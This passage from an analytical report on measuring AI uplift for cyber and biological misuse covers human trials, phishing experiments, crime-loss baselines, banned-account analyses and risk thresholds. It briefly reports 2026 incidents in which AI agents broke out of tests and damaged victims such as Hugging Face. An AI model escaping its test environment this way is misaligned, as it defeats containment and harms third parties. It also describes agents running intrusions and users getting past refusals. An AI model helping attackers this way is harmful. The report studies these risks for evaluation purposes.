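Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as this one had, to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

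Partial progress is more informative. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. A statistical model that pools all five tasks estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. But Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis only after the main measure had proved uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis they had committed to beforehand.

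Help with one task hardly changed the number of people who completed the whole sequence of tasks, which is unsurprising. If AI raises success at growing cells by a quarter and changes nothing else, that number rises from five to about six. Assembling DNA was the more serious obstacle, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

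### Why the results differ

The computer-based trial and the laboratory trial used similar models, so newer AI doesn't explain the gap between their results. Sampling error doesn't fully explain it either. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval means that AI multiplied accuracy by roughly 2.4 to 5.3. That range barely overlaps with the 0.74 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical laboratory task.

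The two trials measured different things. AI can answer a written question directly, but in a laboratory it gives advice that the novice still has to carry out, and the novice has to recognise mistakes. Anthropic's planning trial is closer to the written questions, since a plan can earn a high score without anyone testing it. All three results are consistent with the idea that AI may greatly improve what novices know and help them get started, while adding little, as of mid-2025, to the number who finish difficult laboratory work.

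That result may no longer hold. The laboratory participants got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial, and several generations of models have appeared since. Novices may also have become better at using the models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo, which is an obvious way to get help when an experiment looks wrong.

Trials can't easily keep up with new model releases. A co-author of the laboratory study, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The co-author suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, and using benchmarks to assess individual releases in between. The co-author adds that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, so it wouldn't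 work for open-weight models.

Trial participants also differ from the attackers considered in risk estimates. Paid students stop when the session ends, but a determined attacker might keep going for years, hire help or already have a biology degree. Trials with experts would address part of this difference, but experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for novel research. METR thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now.

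### Deciding in advance how much uplift counts

Developers' thresholds often leave "material" uplift undefined, so Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, define it before collecting data. Their framework specifies who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack a plan must cover and how large a difference must be to count as material.

Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model on 527 participants across all four kinds of weapon. One group wrote an attack plan with only the internet and revised it on another day with AI. A second group wrote a plan without AI and did not revise it, and a third had AI from the start. This let the researchers measure separately whether AI helps people create a plan and whether it helps them improve one they already have. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

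Uplift counted as material only if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant and came to at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate:

| Kind of weapon | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
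| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

The model's chemical and radiological instruction was about equally good, but only the radiological instruction produced material uplift. Good advice adds little if the internet already offers something similar or if the user can't apply it, so expert ratings of a model's answers can't replace a control group. Amazon responded to the radiological result with further training and stricter content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when they retested it.

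The rule was stated in advance, so it can be debated, and it has weaknesses. Requiring an increase of at least ten per cent of the scale is sensible for a quality score but not for a small probability. If AI raised the chance of mass casualties from 2% to 11%, the risk would be more than five times as high, but the nine-point increase would fall short of the minimum. Another measure might still trigger the threshold. The test of revised plans, by contrast, may overstate the effect of AI. Everyone who revised a plan had both AI and several more hours to work on it, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

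The framework also covers whether AI-assisted plans would be reliable enough to work, but the expert ratings on this look doubtful. For chemical plans, the figures used were an 11% chance of releasing the agent and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause mass casualties. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues use for comparison, 214 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, and only 11 of those caused 100 or more casualties.

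### Trials of attack skills

Participants in a cyber trial can attack a simulated system instead of writing a plan, but for years the only studies were small. In early work with the security company Trail of Bits, the British institute now called AISI found that language models could help novices with some malicious tasks, according to Verdict.

Meta ran a larger trial for its 2024 report *CyberSecEval 3*, with 31 security experts and 31 novices from its own staff. They attempted one hacking challenge with the internet alone, then another of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone used AI second, so practice on the first challenge could have made the model look more helpful than it was. The lack of a clear gain is therefore fairly convincing for that model, though no serious attacker would choose it today.

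*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) now provides the main evidence. It reports a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial had 157 participants, about as many as the laboratory trial in biology, and no developer or university appears to have published a larger randomised trial of attack skills. Participants attempted three attacks from start to finish, involving computer networks, operating systems and the discovery of software flaws. Half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots.

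Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. An 18-point gain would matter if it were real. But if each group had 40 novices and about half of them succeeded, the margin of error would be around plus or minus 22 points, so either a harmless model or a fairly dangerous one could have produced this result.

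Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping people get started, either by teaching them the basics or by keeping them motivated. The laboratory trial is consistent with this, since its AI users also began more tasks and got further without finishing more often. This kind of help could increase the number of people who try an attack, even if each attempt remains unlikely to succeed.

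Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures are not statistically significant. They are also hard to interpret, because the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it. AI might help some slower participants finish, which would raise the AI group's average time.

Safeguards affected the result too. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measures what people gain from a model with its safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues tested with the classifiers off. An attacker who could reliably get around the refusals, or who used an open model without safeguards, might gain more than RAND's participants did.

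Smaller studies can't replace a trial of this kind. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate who used an AI agent on five puzzles from an Austrian competition, and compared her with 29 people who had tried the competition's puzzles the year before. The student, one of the two researchers, had no hacking experience but had worked with computer systems for about six years. She tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because the other 29 reported their own times and about half of them said they used AI for individual tasks in their work. Schachner and Wachter present the work as a case study and sensibly avoid significance tests.

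The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive with agents, but less skilled teams did worse. This is the reverse of the pattern among RAND's participants. One plausible explanation is that beginners supervise agents badly, but the beginners who used agents may instead have been weaker to start with. Because teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, the comparison is weaker evidence about cause and effect than a randomized trial of 157 people, even though it covers 1,078 teams.

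AI can also help defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), 58 people looked for phishing emails or network intrusions with the help of a language model. In the phishing task, participants raised fewer false alarms, which saves time but doesn't stop an attack. In the intrusion task, they missed fewer real attacks, which would reduce harm. Trials that give AI only to attackers don't measure either effect.

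### Phishing experiments

Phishing trials reverse the usual design, because the people taking part are the targets. Researchers send them different kinds of email and count who clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did this in 2024 with 101 people, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*:

| Source of the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
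| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human expert | 54% |
| AI that researched the target and wrote the email | 54% |
| The same, with a human checking and correcting the AI | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so the figures in the last three rows each have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which is too wide to rank them. All three are higher than the figure for the generic email by much more than chance would explain.

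The uplift depends on what the criminal would have sent without AI. Someone who would have sent generic emails gets 4.5 times as many clicks, which is a large efficacy uplift. An expert gets no more clicks per email but no longer has to research each victim by hand, and so can send more emails, which is potentially a large volume uplift.

However, a click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, and the study didn't test whether an ordinary company's filters would have stopped the emails. Within those limits, the study is stronger evidence of uplift than any of the hacking trials, and it used models that are now two years old. Its result also fits the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts, in which phishing had the largest increase in harm.

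### When the agent does the work

RAND's hacking trial was out of date by the time it was published in May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues had tested Claude Code on the same challenges that April, and it solved each one in under an hour, whereas the human participants had up to eight hours and a chatbot. Claude Code still needed someone to restart processes that got stuck, but that takes patience more than skill.

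Cyber has few human trials partly because researchers can let the model attempt the attack itself, which is cheaper, faster and easy to repeat when a new model comes out. In biology, they need people in the experiment because a chatbot can't do the lab work. Most developers' cyber thresholds also don't require a human trial.

Agents that work alone also change what a trial would measure. Suppose some participants hand the whole task to an agent and the rest ignore it:

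success with AI = share who use the agent × agent's success rate + share who don't × their own success rate

If 90% of the novices given an AI agent use it, the agent succeeds 95% of the time, and novices alone succeed 5% of the time, the group with AI succeeds 86% of the time. Nearly all of that 86% comes from the agent's own success rate, which researchers can measure without recruiting anyone. The uplift of 81 points would mainly reflect how bad novices are at hacking, and experts using the same agent would have a smaller uplift only because they succeed more often without it.

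People still affect the outcome in ways that tests of an AI agent working alone miss. They have to install the agent, get past its refusals, choose a worthwhile target and turn access into money. They may also help or hinder the agent once it is running. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 41 competitors worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges. Since every competitor had the assistant, this design can't measure uplift over working without AI, but it can show whether human involvement still improves results.

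A trial that records only whether each person completes an attack also doesn't measure the advantage of running many agents at once. If a novice can attack one practice network with a chatbot and 50 with a set of agents, the completion rate could be the same in both conditions. A more useful trial would give each participant a budget, a week and a large number of simulated firms, some with staff defending them, and count how many firms the participant breaks into. That count would reflect both how many attacks each participant can attempt and how likely each attack is to succeed.

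## Do past attacks give a usable baseline?

Trials and simulated networks measure what attackers could do, but a risk estimate also needs to include how often they attack and how much victims lose. These figures look much easier to get for cyber risk than for biological risk, because police, insurers and security firms record thousands of attacks every year. If attacks are independent, chance moves a yearly count of n attacks by about √n, so a count of 10,000 would be off by roughly 1%. By contrast, when an event hasn't happened in T years, the record rules out only yearly rates above about 3 ÷ T (with 95% confidence), so fifty years without a deliberately caused epidemic would still be compatible with a risk of almost 6% a year.

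Chance is a minor problem with the cyber records, though. The larger problems are that they leave out many attacks and that the recent ones come from a period when criminals were already using AI. The records are good enough for spotting a badly wrong estimate of ordinary cybercrime, but much less useful for working out how much AI adds.

### Where the loss figures come from

The most detailed public totals come from complaints that victims send to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, it also gives separate totals for complaints that mention AI:

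| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | 135 | $30 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | 574 | $19 million |
| Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million | 60 | $4 million |
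| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | 803 | $10 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | 16 | $0 |
| All types, including others | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

Most of this money went to fraudsters who persuaded people to hand it over. The crimes that the FBI classes as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers) account for 2.5% of the losses. Most capability thresholds and most of SaferAI's scenarios are about intrusions, so total losses are a poor baseline for them.

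The ransomware figure is also far too low. It averages about $9,000 per complaint, while SaferAI's baseline for a successful attack on a smaller firm is about $815,000. The FBI says its figure doesn't normally include lost business, wages, equipment or the cost of outside help, and that some victims report no loss. The figure also leaves out attacks that firms report directly to an FBI field office.

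A few reports can change such a total substantially. McDonald Hopkins' *The sobering truth of the FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Complaint Center Report* puts reported ransomware losses in 2024 at $12.5 million. They then rose 2.6-fold. Among people aged 60 or over, losses rose from $43,199 to $5.6 million, while complaints rose only from 208 to 358. A few large losses could explain this group's increase, which made up more than a quarter of the overall increase.

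Security companies see many intrusions that are never reported to the FBI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as confirmed disclosures of data to someone unauthorised. Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 44% a year earlier. About 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875.

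Figures like these can be used to check individual factors in a loss model. SaferAI assumes that 30% of ransomware victims pay, which matches Verizon's data almost exactly. SaferAI's average ransom of $550,000 is about four times Verizon's median, but both could be right. If nine victims pay $100,000 each and one pays $4.6 million, the median is $100,000 and the mean is $550,000. A model of expected harm needs the mean, which depends heavily on a few very large payments that the victims may never disclose.

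However, Verizon's data can't be used to estimate the number of attacks. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals, so the count rose by about 80% in a year. Verizon examines more cases every year, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from an increase in crime.

Insurers can calculate a rate because they know how many policies they have sold. If 10,000 insured firms make 150 ransomware claims in a year, the rate is 1.5%. But insurers often require basic security measures before offering cover, and firms don't claim for losses smaller than their deductible, so the rate for uninsured firms may be quite different.

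### Silence, failed attacks and definitions

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* tries to correct for victims who don't report by multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion for 2025. One multiplier is unlikely to suit every crime. Multiplying the FBI's ransomware figure by 7.1 gives about $230 million, just over a quarter of the $813 million in ransoms that a blockchain analysis firm counted in 2024. The firm's count covers the whole world, while the FBI receives reports mostly from Americans, but the count also excludes recovery costs, which make up most of the loss in SaferAI's model.

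Failed attacks are an even bigger gap in the records, because victims often don't notice them and have little reason to report them. SaferAI's baseline has 10 groups making 200 attempts each a year with a 6.4% chance of success, for 128 successful attacks. If each group made 20 attempts with a 64% chance of success, the total would be the same. Loss records would look the same in both cases, but AI that made every attempt succeed would raise the chance of success almost sixteenfold in the first case and by a factor of less than 1.6 in the second.

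Definitions and reporting rules can also distort the baseline. In Verizon's data, 96% of recorded healthcare incidents are breaches, compared with 34% in finance. Verizon warns that differences between industries can come from reporting rules. A hospital that must report lost patient records but not a brief outage would produce this pattern, so hospitals are probably not that much worse at protecting data.

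Definitions of global cost vary even more. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year. A Turkish news report, *Yapay zeka saldırıları yüzde 56 artarken veri ihlali maliyeti 4,99 milyon dolar*, repeats the security company Cobalt's forecast of $13.82 trillion by 2028. Growth in crime could not plausibly explain a 28-fold difference in so short a time, so the two figures must count different things or rest on very different assumptions.

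### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI causes

The FBI's figure of $893 million in AI-related losses is 4.3% of all reported losses, and 71% of it comes from investment fraud. The figure depends on victims noticing that AI was used. Someone who lost their savings may realise later that a video of a celebrity was fake, but a firm with encrypted files can't tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the code that encrypted them. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved.

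Security companies report much higher shares. IBM (2026) found that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", 56% more than a year before. In a Semperis survey of 1,200 professionals, 84% of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*). Both companies sell security products. By contrast, only 16 of the FBI's 3,611 ransomware complaints, or 0.4%, mention AI. The true share for ransomware is probably between the FBI and Semperis figures, but that range is too wide to be much use as a baseline.

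Some of the disagreement between surveys and incident data comes from measuring different things. In the Semperis survey, 59% of respondents had paid a ransom at least once, nearly twice Verizon's 31%. But 69% of the victims had suffered several successful attacks in a year. A firm with an independent 31% chance of paying after each attack has a 52% chance of paying at least once in two attacks and a 67% chance in three.

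IBM puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall. It would be a mistake to read the extra $1 million as the harm AI adds, because attackers who use AI may simply pick bigger firms. An estimate of the harm AI causes has to ask what the same criminals would have taken without it:

loss caused by AI = loss involving AI × (1 − 1 ÷ r)

Here r is the loss in those cases divided by the loss there would have been without AI. If fraudsters would have made as much money with scripts they wrote themselves, r is 1 and AI caused none of the $893 million. If AI doubled the amount they made, r is 2 and AI caused half the loss, or about $447 million. This calculation leaves out crimes that AI makes possible indirectly by giving criminals more time.

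No organisation appears to have published a well-supported estimate of r by December 2026. The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, which is the FBI's figure of $893 million multiplied by 7.1. This calculation assumes that victims who didn't report fraud encountered AI as often as those who did, and it doesn't measure how much victims would have lost without AI.

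Comparing losses before and after capable chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022 does not reliably measure AI's effect. Reported losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and then by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, losses in 2025 would have been almost $40 billion, which would implausibly imply that AI prevented $19 billion of crime. The pandemic and the boom in cryptocurrency probably drove much of the earlier growth, and no one can observe what losses would have been after 2022 without AI. SaferAI therefore has to reconstruct its baseline without AI, and that baseline becomes harder to check every year.

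### What 832 banned accounts show

AI developers can see what attackers ask a model to do, which victims can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched it to the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then listed.

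Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used the AI model to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and 65% used it to disguise code or files. Only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. SaferAI's ransomware model treats preparation as certain to succeed, so in that model the most common use of AI in this sample would mostly affect the number of groups and attempts.

Anthropic gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components:

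| Component | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model able to provide the harmful help, and access through tools that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by investigators and automated classifiers |

Risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to rank cases for attention, including incomplete ones. Suppose a beginner with no bad intentions accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit, and scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. The sum is 50, which would get an investigator's attention, while the product is zero. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account with 80 points doesn't represent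 twice the expected harm of one with 40.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in what attackers do, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise if accounts at medium risk or higher had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. That would be a big change in six months, but possible, since the company was improving its detection throughout. If many accounts score close to the line between low and medium risk, a small general rise in scores would also move many of them across it.

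Some separate evidence suggests that behaviour changed. In the second half of the year, requests for help with finding user accounts on a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This looks like a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but it is modest compared with the jump in the risk categories.

An account's score is only weakly correlated with technical skill and with the number of techniques. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the score, and of 0.27 between the number of techniques and the whole score. Each factor therefore accounts for only 7% to 8% of the variation. They conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

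That may be true, but sampling only banned accounts would weaken the link between skill and risk even if it were strong among all users. Anthropic doesn't ban unskilled people who do nothing dangerous, so the sample lacks cases of low skill and low risk. It may also miss the most skilled attackers, if they are the best at hiding what they do or avoid Claude altogether.

Movement through a victim's network was a better marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of the gap is probably built into the score, since someone working inside a real network shows clearer intent and could have a more serious impact than someone writing code at home.

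The study is good evidence that people are attempting these things with AI, and of which stages of an attack they use it for. It can't show how many attackers there are, how many use other companies' models or open-weight ones, how often they succeed or what their victims lose. It covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught and understood well enough to classify.

Verizon's report doesn't provide independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied it with an analysis of 11 months of the same kind of data. It does show how AI-assisted malware compares with older attacks. Most of it used familiar techniques, with a median of 55 known examples, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved rare ones. This suggests that AI mostly made existing methods easier to use. The National Law Review points out that the report's AI data is already dated and that the report doesn't mention Anthropic's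 Mythos models.

AI companies could better estimate the number of attackers by comparing lists of those they have caught, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. If one company caught 800 attackers, another caught 600, and 40 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 800 × 600 ÷ 40, or 12,000. This assumes that getting caught by one company doesn't change the chance of getting caught by the other, which would be false if the companies shared information. The estimate would also leave out people who use only open-weight models.

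### Two misuse cases from 2025

Individual cases can show which factor in a risk model AI changed. In the extortion case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a single operator used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and demanded money to keep it private. The case bears mainly on the number of attempts per actor, since one person with an AI agent did work that might otherwise have needed a team. It fits poorly with SaferAI's models, in which attempts per actor are never the largest driver of the increase in risk. But one prolific criminal doesn't establish an average, and nobody can calculate a success rate from the 17 victims without knowing how many attempts failed.

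GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported that November. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and it is the only account that Guru and colleagues describe as reaching the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let the AI run large parts of the operation. The AI mapped the victims' systems, exploited a flaw, collected passwords and keys, and used them to go further into the network. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data.

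This case is relevant to the chance of success because the AI completed, against real networks, several of the linked steps whose probabilities SaferAI multiplies together. But it doesn't show that AI raised that chance. A state-sponsored group could presumably have carried out many of these steps with its own staff. If so, the AI mainly saved labour, and its effect would be to increase the number of operations the group can run at once.

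The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face, don't belong in either count. They did damage and are evidence of what models can do, but no person set out to attack those victims, so counting them as misuse would overstate how often people use AI to attack. If a tracker recorded every "AI cyber incident" under one heading, the baseline for misuse would vary with how carefully developers run their own tests.

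### Estimating biological attacks without a record

For biological attacks, analysts have to build the baseline from estimates of its parts. In a study for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti identifies three barriers that currently make it very unlikely that one person or a very small group will cause an epidemic: finding a suitable virus, having the laboratory skills to make it, and planning and carrying out the attack without getting caught. In his main AI scenario, AI weakens the second and third barriers.

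The model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti can look up the first fairly easily. For the others, he draws on case studies of past bioterrorism, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with fields that have more data.

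The ranges he gives show how little this evidence settles. These are his estimates, with 90% ranges:

| | Without the AI capabilities | With AI help in the laboratory and in planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

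The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly chance grows only about sevenfold because most of the newcomers have less relevant training, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. If AI also helped find new viruses, his estimate of expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year.

Both columns share most of their uncertain inputs, so the overlap between their ranges for the yearly chance doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If an attack is twice as likely to become an epidemic as Righetti assumes, both chances roughly double and the ratio between them hardly changes. Similarly, SaferAI's range of 1 to 40 ransomware groups puts baseline losses anywhere from about $10 million to $410 million a year, but the error cancels out in an estimate of how many times AI multiplies the loss. The error doesn't cancel out for an absolute limit on deaths or dollars, so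 such a limit needs a much better baseline than a measure of relative uplift does.

Righetti's central estimates are both so low that the historical record can't be used to tell which is more accurate. His reviewers gave somewhat lower figures but broadly agreed with him, which is reassuring about his reasoning. However, they read his analysis first and had no more attacks to learn from than he did. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models, so even a sensibly structured model can give unreliable results.

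*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes a more automated way to estimate real-world risk from tests. It argues that benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP measure knowledge reliably but provide too little information about that risk. Its score is based on open-ended tasks, and evaluators can compute it automatically as models improve. The paper's concern is that models could help novices outside governments, especially in biology.

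As in SaferAI's simulations, small errors in the estimated chance of success at each stage would compound. Running more simulations reduces random noise but doesn't correct a probability that an evaluator or automated grader got wrong, and there are too few real attacks to reveal the mistake.

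## Can one standard of acceptable risk cover cyber and biological misuse?

A developer that releases a model releases its cyber and biological abilities together, so it has to judge whether both risks are acceptable. Jackson and colleagues note that the 2024 AI Seoul Summit set out to define the point at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. By January 2026, nobody had published thresholds that everyone accepted. Such thresholds could use one number to limit harm from both domains or a separate number for each.

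### How the domains differ

| | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and spread of harm | Mostly money, in many separate losses; deaths are possible if infrastructure fails | Mostly deaths, concentrated in very rare events |
| Actor of concern | Everyone from lone fraudsters to states | Mainly people with limited expertise; also experts working on novel weapons |
| Past cases | Thousands on record every year | Very few in recent decades, and no known large epidemic |
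| Physical bottlenecks | Few, since a computer and a connection are often enough | Laboratory access, materials and manual skill |
| Speed of defence | Days to months for most software; years for some old equipment | Usually months or more for a new vaccine, though isolation can start sooner |
| Defenders' use of the same skill | Direct: finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it | Indirect: the knowledge helps with vaccines and treatments, which people must still develop and deliver |
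| What safeguards can block | Clearly malicious requests, but much attack work looks like defence | Detailed help with a fairly narrow set of dangerous work; suppliers can also refuse materials |

The physical bottlenecks in biological misuse are a line of defence that AI developers don't control. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering the whole supply chain for a biological threat, including protections unrelated to AI. The nearest equivalent in cyber is the victim's own security, which varies greatly between firms.

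The table describes typical cases. A cyberattack that shut down a country's electricity would look more like the biological column in the first and third rows, and that similarity matters more for setting a limit than whether the attack is classed as "cyber".

### Equal averages, different disasters

Suppose one AI model enables 1,000 incidents a year that cost $1 million each. Another creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that costs $1 trillion. Expected annual harm is $1 billion in both cases, so any limit on expected harm treats the two models alike.

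An exceedance limit instead caps the chance that a loss goes above a stated size. It can apply to single events or to a year's total, and here the two versions give opposite verdicts:

| Invented limit | 1,000 incidents of $1 million | 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of at most $500 million a year | Fails | Fails |
| At most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of any single event above $1 billion | Passes | Fails by a factor of ten |
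| At most a 1-in-100 yearly chance that total losses exceed $1 billion | Fails (about 1 in 2) | Passes (1 in 1,000) |

If the small incidents are independent, their number varies by only about 32 from year to year, so the first model causes close to $1 billion in damage every year. The second causes none in 999 years out of 1,000, and the chance of the disaster over a century is only about 10%.

There are good reasons to worry more about the second model. Insurers can compensate 1,000 firms that lose $1 million each, but a $1 trillion loss could bankrupt insurers and overwhelm the people doing repairs, causing further losses. If the $1 trillion already includes those further losses, though, someone who counts every dollar equally has no reason to prefer the first model.

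A limit on single events is also seriously incomplete, because it ignores the total harm from many small ones. If the small incidents rose from 1,000 to a million a year, the first model would cause $1 trillion in losses every year and still meet the limit.

Murray and colleagues want their models to support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage. Their simulations show uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so X% would be the probability that this average is above $Y, not how often a year's losses go above $Y, as in an exceedance limit. For the second invented model, where the average is known to be $1 billion, the simulation would return $1 billion every time and would not show the $1 trillion event.

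### Cyberattacks with a heavy tail

Cyber losses can also arrive all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, attackers will break into about ten firms, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same program, and there is a 1% chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it to break into every firm. The average is still ten firms a year, but in one year out of a hundred all 1,000 are hit.

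The NotPetya worm was a disaster of this sort. Attacks on infrastructure concentrate harm in another way. An attack on a single power company may harm its customers far more than the company itself, and some of them may die.

Analysts often describe losses like these with a Pareto distribution, in which

chance that an incident costs more than x = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A low α means a heavy tail. The table assumes 1,000 incidents a year that cost at least $1 million each:

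| α | Expected annual harm | Events above $1 billion | Their share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | One in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | One in 32 years | 3% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | One in 2 years | 50% |

Between the first and last rows, expected harm grows about fivefold, while billion-dollar events become 500 times as frequent. Whether cyber risk stays within an exceedance limit therefore depends heavily on α, which analysts must estimate from the few largest losses on record. Real losses are bounded, so the true averages would be lower than these, especially in the last row.

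AI could change both the number of cyber incidents and the likelihood of extreme losses. Help with writing phishing emails mostly adds ordinary incidents, while help with finding flaws in software that millions of organisations share could make extreme losses more likely. Average losses might barely change as a result, so a limit on the average could leave this risk uncontrolled. Whatever limit applies to fraud, the largest cyberattacks need the same kind of exceedance limit as biological attacks, which caps the probability of losses above a given size.

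### Limits in current laws and codes

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes something close to the necessary analysis but no numerical standard of acceptable risk. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Developers who follow it model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity. They can express the estimate as a range of probabilities and euros or as a word such as "moderate".

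Developers must then compare each risk with measurable tiers. They have to define the tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk. They also need a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and failed safeguards. They may proceed only if they find each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but have to fix it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

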